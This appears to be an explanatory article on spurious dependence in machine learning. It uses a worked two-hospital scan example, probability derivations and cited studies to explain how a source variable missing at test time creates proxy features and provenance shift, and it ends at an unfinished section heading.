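# Spurious Dependence on Variables Present in Training Data but Unavailable at Test Time

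## Training data, later use, and the variables that go missing between them

A machine-learning model has a spurious dependence when it learns a link between its input and the answer that exists only because of how people produced or collected the training data. The link often runs through a variable that the model will not have later, such as the hospital that took a scan, the website that published a text or the annotator who labeled it. The model's predictions can look excellent as long as that variable behaves as it did in training. They become unreliable when the variable changes or disappears, and the usual accuracy test may not detect the problem in advance.

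Most research on the problem concerns supervised learning, the standard way to build a predictor from examples. Each example pairs an input, written X, with a label, written Y. For a spam filter, X is the text of a message and Y is whether the recipient marked it as junk. Training searches for a function f whose predictions f(X) match the labels well on average. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook of machine learning, write the quantity to minimize as

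(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where n is the number of examples and the loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Only inputs and labels appear in this formula. It has no term for why a feature of the input goes with the label, so a feature that works for a bad reason can lower the average just as well as one that works for a good reason.

The formula does not include the source of an example, written Z. The source (or provenance) is where the example came from, such as a hospital, study, website or dataset. It is one item of metadata, the recorded facts about an example that are not part of its content. For the spam filter, Z might be the company whose mailboxes supplied the message.

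To find out how a model does on cases it has not seen, practitioners split their examples, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the simple trick on which the whole field depends. It assumes that all the examples are independent draws from one population. A random split makes the two parts alike, but it cannot make them resemble the cases the model is given at test time, which here means any use of the model after training, including deployment. An evaluation on held-out data produced in the same way as the training data is an in-distribution test, and its result holds for more data of that kind.

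Early work on handwriting recognition shows that what a test score measures depends on how the data is split. Around 1960, Woody Bledsoe had characters from 50 writers. He trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other 10, in what Hardt and Recht think may be the first use of a train-test split, so his error rate measured how well the method read handwriting from new writers. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s, was built from a training set written by US Census Bureau employees and a test set written by high school students. Its creators shuffled the two sets together and split them again. A score on the shuffled digits measures how well a model reads more handwriting from the same mixture, but not how well a model trained only on the employees' digits would read the students'.

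### Common causes and proxies

What follows relies mainly on two ideas from probability, conditional probability and conditional independence. The conditional probability P(Y | X) is the share of cases with Y among the cases with X, such as the chance of rain on a day that begins with dark clouds rather than on any day. Two variables X and Y are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. They are conditionally independent given Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, when this holds among cases with the same value of Z. For example, children's height and vocabulary are related because older children are taller and know more words, but among children of exactly the same age, there is no reason to expect the taller ones to know more.

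Age is a common cause (or confounder) here, a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through an example by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The leading man and leading lady of a traveling theatre troupe usually eat at the same restaurant. On one night in ten the food is tainted, and each of them falls ill with probability 0.8. On other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1. So each actor is ill on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of nights. If the two illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17, or about 2.9%, of nights. Instead, both are ill on 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 7.3% of nights, two and a half times as often, although neither actor infects the other. Among only the nights with tainted food, or only the nights without it, the illnesses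 are independent. Reichenbach said that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

A correlation that comes from a common cause is real and can be used for prediction, but it may not hold when circumstances change. Hardt and Recht describe a hypothetical population in which half the people exercise. Those who exercise are never overweight and never get heart disease. Those who don't are overweight with probability 1/3 and, independently, get heart disease with probability 1/3. The rate of heart disease is then 1/6 overall but 1/3 among the overweight, because only people who don't exercise are overweight. If some outside force makes everyone overweight without changing who exercises, the rate among the overweight falls to 1/6, because being overweight no longer indicates that a person doesn't exercise.

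In machine learning, a feature like weight in this story is called a proxy, an input feature that reveals a variable the model does not receive. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for testing text classifiers, gives the example of clinical notes from several sites, where staff at one site use a characteristic acronym. The acronym has nothing to do with the patient's condition. But if the condition is more common in that site's notes, a model can use the acronym to identify the site and predict the condition more often for notes from there. Leaving the site's name out of the input does not prevent this, because the text still reveals the site.

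Tan and colleagues assume the diagram X ← Z → Y for such data, with the source Z as a common cause of the input X and the label Y. The clinical notes used in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) show how a hospital can "cause" a label. The notes came from two sources and were labeled by whether they documented drug abuse. The share that did was 41.1% of 2,528 notes on chronic pain patients at the University of Washington, but 19.8% of 1,877 intensive care discharge notes from MIMIC, a public database of hospital records. Ding and colleagues think the gap probably reflects how the notes were sampled at each site rather than how common drug abuse was there. The builders of the dataset had used a selection procedure that favored notes with risk factors such as substance use and homelessness. So the source influenced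 both the wording of the notes and the share of positive labels, which it affected largely through decisions about what to collect. Ding and colleagues call this "confounding by provenance". They describe their own diagram as non-causal, which is a fair caution against reading the arrow from Z to Y too literally.

Selection can also link variables that have no common cause. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, imagine a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, then horror films in the dataset will have unusually high ratings. This selection rule creates a correlation between genre and rating in the sample, but a model that has to rate every horror film will be given many bad ones. The remedy can depend on whether a common cause or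 a selection rule produced the link. The two cases look much the same in training, because in both a proxy for the genre or the source helps to predict the label.

Source is also rarely a single variable. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026) examines 5,814 mouse skull scans from 23 separate studies and lists three kinds of differences that a model could exploit by recognizing which study a scan came from. These are technical differences (scanner, protocol, batch, operator), differences in study design (which animals the researchers bred or chose and how they treated them), and differences in biological background such as strain, sex and age, which affect the skull but are not what the label denotes. Only the technical differences are artifacts in the usual sense. The collection's records give each animal's study, strain and sex,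 but not its litter, scanner or scanning session, so the study stands in for many unrecorded variables.

"Spurious" therefore cannot just mean "irrelevant to the subject". Veitch and colleagues leave much of the judgment to the analyst, who has to decide whether a model may rely on a variable such as genre for a given use. They do identify one clear case, which depends on dividing the input into the part that Z influences and the part that it does not. The link between Y and Z is "purely spurious" if the influenced part adds no information about Y once Z and the uninfluenced part are known.

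### Three ways for a variable to be missing

The variables at issue all affected the training data but are unavailable to the model at test time. They differ in who had access to them during training.

(a) The variable shaped the data but was never an input, and it may or may not have been recorded. In Schuler and Schuler's data, the study each scan came from was recorded, but the networks they trained received only the image. Tan and colleagues also assume that the developer can see Z during training and validation but not at test time. They point out that without a record of Z, or at least a proxy, there is no mathematical way to identify a shift in how the label depends on the source.

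(b) A demonstrator or teacher saw the variable and the model did not. Suppose a driver pulls over on hearing a siren, and a model learns to drive from silent video of the trip. The siren explains why the driver pulled over, but it is absent from the model's input both in training and later. Information that only the teacher has is called privileged information. It need not concern the source of the data, and it may bear directly on the right action, unlike a source that merely happened to supply more positive labels.

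(c) The variable was an input in training, but users or developers leave it out afterwards. For example, a language model might train on web pages that each begin with their URL, then answer questions that come without one. The model needed no proxy for the URL during training because it had the URL itself, but it may have had little practice working without it.

The same variable can go missing in any of these ways. For example, a hospital's name can be recorded in a spreadsheet that the model never receives, known to the radiologist who labels the scans, or entered on the input form during training but left blank in later use.

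### Two hospitals

A small invented example makes it possible to calculate what each arrangement leads to. A developer trains a model to detect a disease from scans. Half of the patients come from hospital A and half from hospital B. In the training data, 80% of A's patients and 20% of B's have the disease. Two features of a scan matter. The first is a mark S that the scanner leaves on the image, which shows perfectly which hospital took it. The other is a real sign of the disease, T, which appears in 70% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, at both hospitals alike. For 1,000 patients the numbers are these:

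| | Sick, with T | Sick, without T | Healthy, with T | Healthy, without T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (S shows A) | 280 | 120 | 30 | 70 |
| Hospital B (S shows B) | 70 | 30 | 120 | 280 |

In the notation above, X consists of S and T, Y is the disease and Z is the hospital. S is a perfect proxy for Z. Every scan from the same hospital carries the same mark, so S and Y are conditionally independent given Z. T and Z are conditionally independent given Y because the sign is as common among sick patients at A as at B, and the same is true for healthy patients. A's patients may be sick much more often because A is a specialist center to which doctors refer serious cases, or because the developer asked A for scans of sick patients and B for a control group.

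In case (a), the hospital's name stays in the developer's records and the model receives only the scan. The question is how far its predictions rest on S rather than T, and what happens to them once the disease is no longer four times as common among A's patients. In case (b), the model learns from a doctor who had also read a blood test. The question is what it learns from decisions based partly on information it doesn't receive, and whether it ends up acting as though it had that information. In case (c), the hospital's name was a field in the training input but is blank in use. The question is whether the model then predicts as well as one trained without the field.

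## How a shared source creates a false dependence

In the two-hospital example, the scanner mark predicts the disease better than the real sign does, even though the mark has nothing to do with the disease. The mark identifies the hospital, and the disease was far more common among one hospital's training patients than the other's. A short derivation shows how these two facts combine.

### The two factors

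Let S be a feature, such as the mark, that depends on the source Z and is linked to the label Y only through it. The law of total probability splits the chance of the label given the feature into one case for each possible source z:

P(Y | S) = sum over z of P(Y | z, S) × P(z | S).

Among scans from one hospital, the mark gives no information about who is sick, so P(Y | z, S) is the same as P(Y | z). The formula becomes

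P(Y | S) = sum over z of P(Y | z) × P(z | S).

Tan and colleagues call P(z | S) the inference mechanism and P(Y | z) the provenance mechanism. The first is the probability that input S came from source z, and the second is how common the label was in the training data from that source. A neural network learns one mapping from scans to predictions and doesn't have to compute the two separately. The formula gives the prediction that best fits the training data for a model that sees only S.

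Suppose the mark is imperfect and identifies the right hospital only 90% of the time. A scan with A's mark then has a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% chance of coming from a sick patient, and a scan with B's mark has a 26% chance. This gap of 48 percentage points is the product of the 60-point difference in disease rates between the hospitals and the 80-point difference between the two marks in the chance that a scan came from A (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). If either difference were zero, the mark would not help predict disease.

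The same product appears in linear regression. In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) model an outcome y that depends on an input x with coefficient β₁ and on a confounder z with coefficient β₂. If z also varies with x, with slope δ₁, leaving z out of the regression gives an estimated coefficient on x of β₁ + β₂δ₁. The extra term, called omitted-variable bias, is the product of how strongly the confounder is associated with the outcome (β₂) and with the input (δ₁).

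A model can usually still infer the source from new data. A scanner leaves the same mark on next year's images, and hospital staff keep using their acronyms. Networks can also learn to tell which dataset a new image came from. Each hospital's label rates are less dependable, because they reflect which patients it treats and which of them the developer included. Both can change while the scans look the same. P(z | S) can also change, because by Bayes' rule it depends on each hospital's share of the scans as well as on how often each scanner produces the mark. If hospital A later supplied nine-tenths of the scans, an ambiguous mark would come from A more often than it did in training.

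The step from P(Y | z, S) to P(Y | z) does not hold for every feature that researchers have called spurious. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares the words "Titanic" and "not" in film reviews. If a search engine tends to return favorable reviews of famous films, "Titanic" will be correlated with positive reviews in the data, but replacing it with another title would not change the reviewer's opinion, whereas removing "not" often would. The formula covers only "Titanic", because "not" carries information about the label even among reviews from a single source. Some words have both kinds of link. Crowdworkers asked to write a sentence contradicting another one tended to negate the original, which strengthened a link between negation and contradiction that already exists in the language.

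### Reversing the two hospitals

A model that receives both the mark and the real sign can do no better on the training data than to learn the disease rate for each kind of scan. Of the 310 scans from A that show the sign, for example, 280 came from sick patients. The last column of this table gives the true rates if the hospitals later swap disease rates, so that 20% of A's patients and 80% of B's are sick:

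| Scan | Sick patients in training | Learned probability | True probability after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, sign | 280 of 310 | 0.903 | 0.368 |
| Hospital A, no sign | 120 of 190 | 0.632 | 0.097 |
| Hospital B, sign | 70 of 190 | 0.368 | 0.903 |
| Hospital B, no sign | 30 of 310 | 0.097 | 0.632 |

The classifier predicts disease when the learned probability is above 0.5. The sign raises that probability considerably at both hospitals but never moves it across the threshold. The classifier's decisions therefore depend only on the scanner mark, and it predicts disease for all of A's patients and none of B's. In the training data, these predictions are correct for 400 of the 500 patients at each hospital, an accuracy of 80%. A classifier that used only the sign would be correct for 70%, so the one that uses the mark would score higher on an in-distribution test.

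After the swap, the same decisions are right for only 100 of the 500 patients at each hospital, so accuracy falls to 20%. The classifier that uses only the sign stays at 70%, because the sign is still present in 70% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. Its prediction for a patient would be the same if that patient had gone to the other hospital, a property called counterfactual invariance.

Checking the usual summary figures would not reveal the problem, because half of the patients are still sick, half of the scans still come from each hospital, and half still show the sign. Only the match between hospital and disease has changed. Less extreme changes reduce accuracy less. If a share r of A's patients and 1 − r of B's are sick, the classifier that follows the mark has accuracy r. It is more accurate than the sign when r is above 70%, and no better than chance when the disease is equally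 common at both hospitals.

### Provenance shift and the history of the term

Tan and colleagues define provenance shift as a difference in P(Y | Z) between training and test time while the causal diagram X ← Z → Y stays the same. The overall frequency of the label, P(Y), and each source's share of the data, P(Z), can stay the same, and no new source has to appear at test time. Provenance shift therefore differs from better-known problems such as label shift, in which P(Y) changes, and subpopulation shift, in which P(Z) changes.

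One example is a model that looks for discussions of patients' goals for end-of-life care. Some of its training notes come from palliative care specialists and the rest from a random sample of emergency admissions, so the discussions are much more common in the specialists' notes. Later the specialists begin to screen patients at random, and the hospital that handles the emergencies opens a wing for intensive care planning. A model that learned the old rates could then overestimate how often the discussions appear in the specialists' notes and underestimate how often they appear in the emergency hospital's notes.

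The idea comes from work on classifying people by their writing. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, Landeiro and Culotta (2016) distinguished a change in P(Y | Z) from changes in P(X) or P(Y), which earlier researchers had studied. In one experiment, they predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They varied the share of men among the New Yorkers between training and testing but kept the overall proportions of cities and genders fixed. On one of their three datasets, accuracy fell from 85% to 60% as this kind of mismatch grew.

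*Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) used the name "confounding bias shift" and dealt with unrecorded confounders. By 2018 Landeiro and Culotta had shortened the name to "confounding shift". They said it occurs when Z influences both X and Y, and P(Y | Z) changes between training and testing. Their example is a classifier that detects smokers from their tweets. If 90% of the women in the training data smoke but only 50% of the men, the classifier will treat words that women use more often as evidence of smoking. It will then make many mistakes on new users if only 10% of the women among them smoke. They give two reasons to expect such changes. Labels are expensive, so training sets are small and can contain chance correlations. Relationships also change over time, as when a topic that once marked supporters of one party comes to mark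 supporters of another.

In these studies, Z was usually a trait of the author or the subject, such as gender or film genre. Ding and colleagues applied the idea to the institution that supplied a clinical note. In 2023 they formally defined confounding by provenance, which they had noticed in earlier projects. Tan and colleagues introduced the most recent name, "provenance shift", and describe it as a form of Landeiro and Culotta's confounding shift.

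Tan and colleagues also ran a version of the two-hospital reversal on real text. They made positive labels about four times as common in one source as in the other, which implies rates of about 80% and 20%, since both labels and both sources were equally frequent overall. They then tested the models with the rates swapped. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of source and label where a model does worst, was 83% for detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, 51% for detecting hate speech and 37% for predicting death from hospital records. Drug abuse may have been the easiest case because notes that document it tend to mention it outright. Performance on the swapped data did not approach performance on the original mixture at any point in training on any of the three tasks, so stopping earlier would not have solved the problem.

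### Common cause and selection

*Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (Makino, Geras and Cho, 2022) defines a spurious dependency as a statistical dependency that no causal link supports. Either a common cause or selection can produce one.

Veitch and colleagues illustrate the common-cause route with a model that predicts from a product review's text how many readers will vote it "helpful". Book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may also be readier to give helpful votes. The type of product then influences both the tone of a review and its votes, so a model can learn to predict more helpful votes for upbeat reviews. This link exists among all the reviews on the site, not just those in the sample. It weakens or disappears if the mix of products changes, for instance if books were rare in training but are common when the model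 is in use.

In the selection route, whether an example is included depends on both Y and Z, as with the horror films that needed 100 reviews, and Y and Z are linked only in the sample. The two-hospital table could have arisen this way. Suppose hospitals A and B each have 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, so the disease is equally common at both. The developer takes 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy patients from A, and 20% of the sick and 80% of the healthy patients from B. This gives 400 sick and 100 healthy patients from A, and 100 sick and 400 healthy patients from B, as in the table. On all 2,000 patients, the classifier that follows the mark is right 50% of the time, and the one that uses the sign is still right 70% of the time.

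The training data are identical in the two cases, but the cases differ in how long the mark stays useful. If A is a specialist center, the disease really is more common there, and the mark stays useful as long as doctors keep referring the same kinds of patients. If the developer's choices created the imbalance, the mark stops predicting the disease as soon as the model receives everyone who comes for a scan.

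Ucuzal, Colak and Guldogan (2026), in *Development of Hybrid Deep Learning Systems*, describe how an attempt to fix one imbalance produced another. Their main dataset for classifying ultrasound images of thyroid nodules as benign or malignant, TN5000, came from a cancer hospital and contained 3,574 malignant images but only 1,426 benign ones. To even out the classes, they added 1,905 benign images, and no malignant ones, from a collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle. Whether an image was included now depended on both its source and its label. A rule that ignored the nodules and called every Kaggle image benign and every TN5000 image malignant would be right for (1,905 + 3,574) / 6,905 = 79.35% of the images. Five of the eleven networks scored below that, and the best reached 83.30%. Ucuzal and colleagues point out that these scores don't prove that the networks recognized the source,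 but overall accuracy can't rule it out. In routine practice, roughly 5–15% of thyroid nodules are malignant, compared with 71% in TN5000 and none in the Kaggle images.

Selection can also enter through quality control. Image classifiers did worse on a replica of the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, than on the original. The replica's builders had chosen images to match the originals in the share of annotators who accepted each label as correct. That share depends on both the image and the label, so matching on it can create a link between them. Makino and colleagues suggest that this link may explain the drop in accuracy.

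Tan and colleagues' definition of provenance shift, read literally, covers only common causes. But one of their examples is a change in selection, in which a hospital stops choosing notes for their likely relevance and switches to its ordinary flow of notes. The two-factor formula holds whether the dependence comes from a common cause or from selection, provided that selection depends only on the source and the label. The mark then still carries no information about the disease among the selected patients of one hospital.

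### Why training settles on the proxy

Training minimizes average loss, so it favors a proxy, such as the scanner mark, that predicts the label better than the real evidence does. Networks also come to rely on features that predict no better than the alternatives if those features are easier to extract from the input.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on datasets in which several features each determined the label completely. The networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature. One dataset had a single simple feature and 249 complex ones. After all the complex features were scrambled, the network still ranked positive cases above negative ones perfectly, but scrambling the simple feature alone reduced its ranking to chance. Networks trained on data without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, which shows that networks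 could learn them.

A network can favor a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. They generated data with a "core" feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that did so no more often, and made the shortcut more available by amplifying it in the input. They compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier, since some use of the shortcut can be optimal. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, even though it was right only 85% of the time. This bias grew with the number of layers and was small in linear models. In a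 version with images, the features were the colors of a circle and a square, and the network relied more on the color of the larger shape even when that color was less predictive.

According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label gets stronger. If one hospital supplied nearly all of the positive cases, its mark would therefore be both more predictive and easier to learn.

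*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) measures both properties in bits by treating learning as data compression. Each model's total is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the number needed to record the N training labels for someone who already has its predictions. The description length is fixed, while the bits needed for the labels grow with N. When data are scarce, the model with the lowest total is usually a simple one that predicts moderately well. As data accumulate, a more complicated model that predicts better can reach a lower total, because it saves more bits on the labels than its longer description adds.

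For the two hospitals, recording a label takes an average of 0.881 bits with the sign alone, 0.722 with the mark alone and 0.645 with both. If the mark is also simpler to describe than the sign, a model that uses only the sign never gives the shortest total description of model and labels, however many scans the developer collects. If instead the sign is very simple and the mark is a faint pattern, adding the mark might lengthen the model by 5,000 bits while saving 0.236 bits per scan. The model with the shortest total description then uses information about the hospital only if there are more than about 21,000 scans.

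So more data can move a learner toward a robust feature or away from it. Marty and colleagues describe a lower limit on the amount of data, below which a learner uses a crude shortcut, and an upper limit, above which it replaces a robust feature with a complicated model that infers the source. This model computes the same kind of sum as before, adding up p(y | x, e) × p(e | x) over the environments e, which are their equivalent of sources. It is the most accurate model on the training mixture, but it can fail when the environments change. They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits to which they had added misleading colors and watermarks that differed between environments. As the amount of data grew, networks moved from one feature to another as the theory predicted. The evidence for these preferences comes mostly from data that researchers built or altered, where they knew how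 strong and how complex each feature was, but nobody knows how complex a feature the hospital is in a real collection of scans.

### Labels that occur in one source only

In the examples with two hospitals, each hospital supplied both sick and healthy patients. Suppose instead that all of A's patients in the training data are sick and all of B's are healthy, and that a certain shadow appears in 70% of A's scans and 30% of B's. The disease might cause the shadow, or A's scanner might produce it more often. Both explanations fit the data equally well. More scans of the same kind would not distinguish them, because their predictions differ only for healthy patients at A and sick patients at B, and the data contain neither.

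The criterion for a proxy also fails when everyone at a hospital has the same label. The scanner mark qualified because it was independent of the disease within each hospital, but with only one label per hospital, every feature meets that condition, including a real symptom. The definition of provenance shift still applies, since a single healthy patient at hospital A would bring its disease rate below the 100% in the training data. But the training data can't show how a model would do on that patient.

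Schuler and Schuler call this arrangement source-nested label confounding. In their collection of mouse skulls, each of the 16 gene labels came from only one study. They note that existing tests for a learned confounder shuffle the labels within a source or resample the sources within a label, which can't be done when the source has only one label or the label has only one source. When a source contributes several labels, a developer can still compare those labels with each other. In the thyroid data, all the malignant images came from TN5000, but so did 1,426 benign ones, so a developer could check whether a network tells the two apart within that dataset.

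Later data sometimes contain combinations that were missing from earlier data. In one experiment, Landeiro and Culotta (2016) trained classifiers to tell Liberal from Conservative members of the Canadian Parliament by their speeches. In the 36th Parliament every Liberal belonged to the governing party, so a classifier could not learn from those speeches whether a phrase was typical of Liberals or of whoever was in power. By the 39th Parliament the Conservatives were governing, and the two explanations led to opposite predictions. When they added speakers from the 39th Parliament to the training data a few at a time, an ordinary classifier recovered, but it was among the slowest of the methods they compared.

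## How a false dependence differs from ordinary performance loss

A model usually makes more mistakes when it isn't given the hospital a scan came from. This is ordinary performance loss, the fall in accuracy of a model that makes the best use of the information it still has. A false dependence can also lower accuracy, because the model still has information about the hospital and uses it according to rates from training that no longer hold. Ordinary loss has an upper limit and leaves the model's probabilities correct on average, but a false dependence can make a model worse than one that ignores its input.

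### The cost of knowing less

Log loss makes the comparison exact. The loss on each prediction is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. A 50% prediction always has a loss of 1 bit. A 90% prediction has a loss of 0.15 bits if it is right and 3.3 bits if it is wrong.

Suppose a model used to have both the input X and the source Z, and now has only X. The best it can do is apply the law of total probability and average over the possible sources, weighting each one by how likely it is given the input. Its average log loss is then H(Y | X), the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains for someone who knows X. With the source as well, the loss was H(Y | X, Z). The increase is

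H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z) = I(Y; Z | X).

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between label and source, or how much the source adds about the label once the input is known. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) shows that if processing the data must never make extra information look more useful, this is the only possible measure of benefit for labels with three or more possible values, apart from a change of units. For labels with two values, other measures also qualify, including one based on squared error.

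The same principle holds for other ways of scoring forecasts. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that adding information always improves the ideal forecast unless it leaves that forecast unchanged. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) states that, for time series under log loss, an extra variable helps only as far as it raises the predictors' mutual information with the outcome.

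For the two hospitals, suppose the scanner mark is cropped out of every image, so that X is the sign alone. If the disease rates stay as they were in training, a model that receives the hospital's name separately has a log loss of 0.645 bits. Without the name, a scan that shows the sign has a 62% chance of coming from A, where the sign means a 90.3% chance of disease, and a 38% chance of coming from B, where it means a 36.8% chance. The weighted average gives a 70% chance of disease. The same calculation gives 30% for scans without the sign, and the log loss rises to 0.881 bits. This increase of 0.236 bits per patient is due to the missing name, and no training method can remove it using the sign alone.

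The model that averages correctly is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the disease occurs. For example, 70% of the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of disease are sick. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible predictor from a given input is always calibrated, although a calibrated predictor need not be the best. (Predicting 50% for every patient would also be calibrated here.) But the model is calibrated only across all the patients together. Among patients with the sign, 90% of those at hospital A are sick and 37% of those at hospital B, so the 70% prediction is too low at A and too high at B. A developer who checked calibration at each hospital separately would find errors even though the model does not use the hospital to make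 its predictions.

If the mark stays in the image, I(Y; Z | X) is zero, because the mark already identifies the hospital. Deleting the hospital's name then does not reduce accuracy on an in-distribution test, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the model never used the hospital's identity.

### The cost of using outdated rates

The table compares the two kinds of loss. "Sign and hospital" is the model learned from the training data, with its probabilities unchanged. It either reads the hospital from the mark or is given the hospital's name.

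| Model and conditions | Log loss (bits per patient) |
|---|---|
| Sign and hospital, disease rates as in training | 0.645 |
| Sign alone, at any of the rates in this table | 0.881 |
| A 50% prediction for everyone | 1.000 |
| Sign and hospital, disease equally common at both | 1.160 |
| Sign and hospital, disease rates reversed | 1.676 |

Once the rates reverse, the model with more information does worse than a coin flip. Most of the drop in performance at hospital A comes from healthy patients. When a healthy patient's scan shows the sign, the model assigns only a 9.7% probability to the patient being healthy, a loss of 3.4 bits. Hospital A had 30 such patients among its 500 in training, and it has 120 after the reversal.

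Ordinary loss can't become this large. Averaging correctly over a missing variable leaves a log loss of H(Y | X). This is never more than H(Y), the loss from predicting the overall disease rate for everyone, which is 1 bit in this example. The loss from a false dependence has no such limit, because it grows with the model's confidence in its wrong predictions. If a model had learned to assign disease a probability of 99.9% for every scan from one hospital, its loss on each healthy patient there would be about 10 bits.

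### Splitting the squared error

Squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for sick, 0 for healthy), can isolate the part of the error that comes from a spurious feature. The split appears in Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, who divide the input into a core feature and a spurious one. Let h be the model's prediction, and let h̄ be the average of h over the spurious feature among cases with the same core feature. Then

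E[(h − Y)²] = E[(h̄ − Y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²],

where E is the average over cases at test time. The last term is the variation in the predictions that the spurious feature causes. It is zero if the model ignores that feature and positive otherwise.

If the disease becomes equally common at both hospitals, the model predicts 0.903 or 0.368 for scans with the sign, depending on the mark, and 0.632 or 0.097 for scans without it. These predictions average 0.636 and 0.364. Predicting the averages would give a squared error of 0.214, slightly worse than the 0.210 of a model trained on the sign alone, which predicts 0.7 and 0.3. Each actual prediction lies 0.2674 from its average, and the square of that distance adds 0.072, so the model's total error is 0.286. Predicting 50% for everyone would give 0.25.

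The split requires that, at test time, the spurious feature carry no information about the label once the core feature is fixed. The mark meets this condition when both hospitals have the same disease rate, so the split correctly measures the error added when the link between mark and disease vanishes. Under the training rates, the mark does not meet the condition, and the variation it causes, 0.067, reduces the error from 0.210 to a true value of 0.143 instead of adding to it. After a full reversal, the formula would understate the error, giving 0.294 when the true value is 0.429, because the mark is now associated with the opposite label.

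Tanaka and colleagues derived the formula to explain an experiment on choosing between optimization algorithms, programs that search for the lowest value of a function. Their model used 59 numerical features of a problem to predict how often one algorithm would beat another on it. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without changing their order does not affect which one wins, but it does change 23 of the features. The model's R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions explain) was 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on stretched versions of them, although the right answers were identical. A model trained on only the 36 unaffected features had an R² of 0.45 on both sets.

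The 23 features don't meet the condition exactly because they also carry some information that survives the stretching. Tanaka and colleagues apply the formula only to the part that doesn't survive. The drop would probably appear with other functions too. The advantage of the 36 features is less certain, because its interval included zero when Tanaka and colleagues allowed for a different choice of the 24 underlying functions.

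### What it means to rely on the source

A model's output can differ between sources even if the model doesn't use the source. In the training data, the classifier that uses only the sign predicts disease for 310 of A's 500 patients and 190 of B's, because A has more sick patients. Spisak (2022) explains in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* that a plain association between predictions and a confounder is not enough to show bias, because when the label is associated with the confounder, the outputs of a model that ignores the confounder can be too.

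The remedy is to compare patients with the same label. In this sense, a model relies on the source if its output still varies with Z when Y is fixed. The sign-only classifier predicts disease for 70% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones at both hospitals, so it does not rely on the source. The classifier that follows the mark does, because it predicts disease for all of A's sick patients and none of B's. In symbols, a model does not rely on the source if f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Tan and colleagues adopt this condition as their training goal for robustness to provenance shift, and statisticians have built formal tests for it.

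The definition can give a misleading result when the two hospitals see different mixes of severe and mild disease. Suppose the sign appears in 90% of severe cases, 50% of mild cases and 30% of healthy people at both hospitals. Three-quarters of A's sick patients are severe cases, but only a quarter of B's are. The sign-only classifier then detects 80% of the sick patients at A and 60% at B. Among patients with the same label, its output varies with the hospital, so by the definition it relies on the source. Yet it never uses the scanner mark and would give the same patient the same prediction at either hospital.

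Pfohl and colleagues show that this problem is general. Under what they call presentation shift, the label is equally common in two groups but the inputs that go with it differ. Even the best possible model that never sees the group can then fail the condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The same can happen under covariate shift, where the groups have different inputs but a given input implies the same chance of the label in both. They prove that the condition holds for a group-blind model only under label shift, where the label's frequency differs between groups but sick patients look alike in both. The original two hospitals are an example of label shift.

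In the severity example, the dependence disappears when Y records severity instead of just sick or healthy, because the classifier detects 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild cases at each hospital. Where nobody has recorded severity, a difference between sources among cases with the same label is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a false dependence.

The right comparison also depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant model satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its signs on a scan. When the input causes the label, as a review's text influences how many readers vote it helpful, and a common cause links the label to Z, the model instead satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z, without holding the label fixed. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so a developer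 who applies the wrong one may penalize a good model. A model that satisfies the right condition may still not be counterfactually invariant, because these conditions concern groups rather than individuals. For example, a model could change its prediction for many of the patients who moved between hospitals and still detect the same share of sick patients at each hospital.

### Signs that separate the two failures

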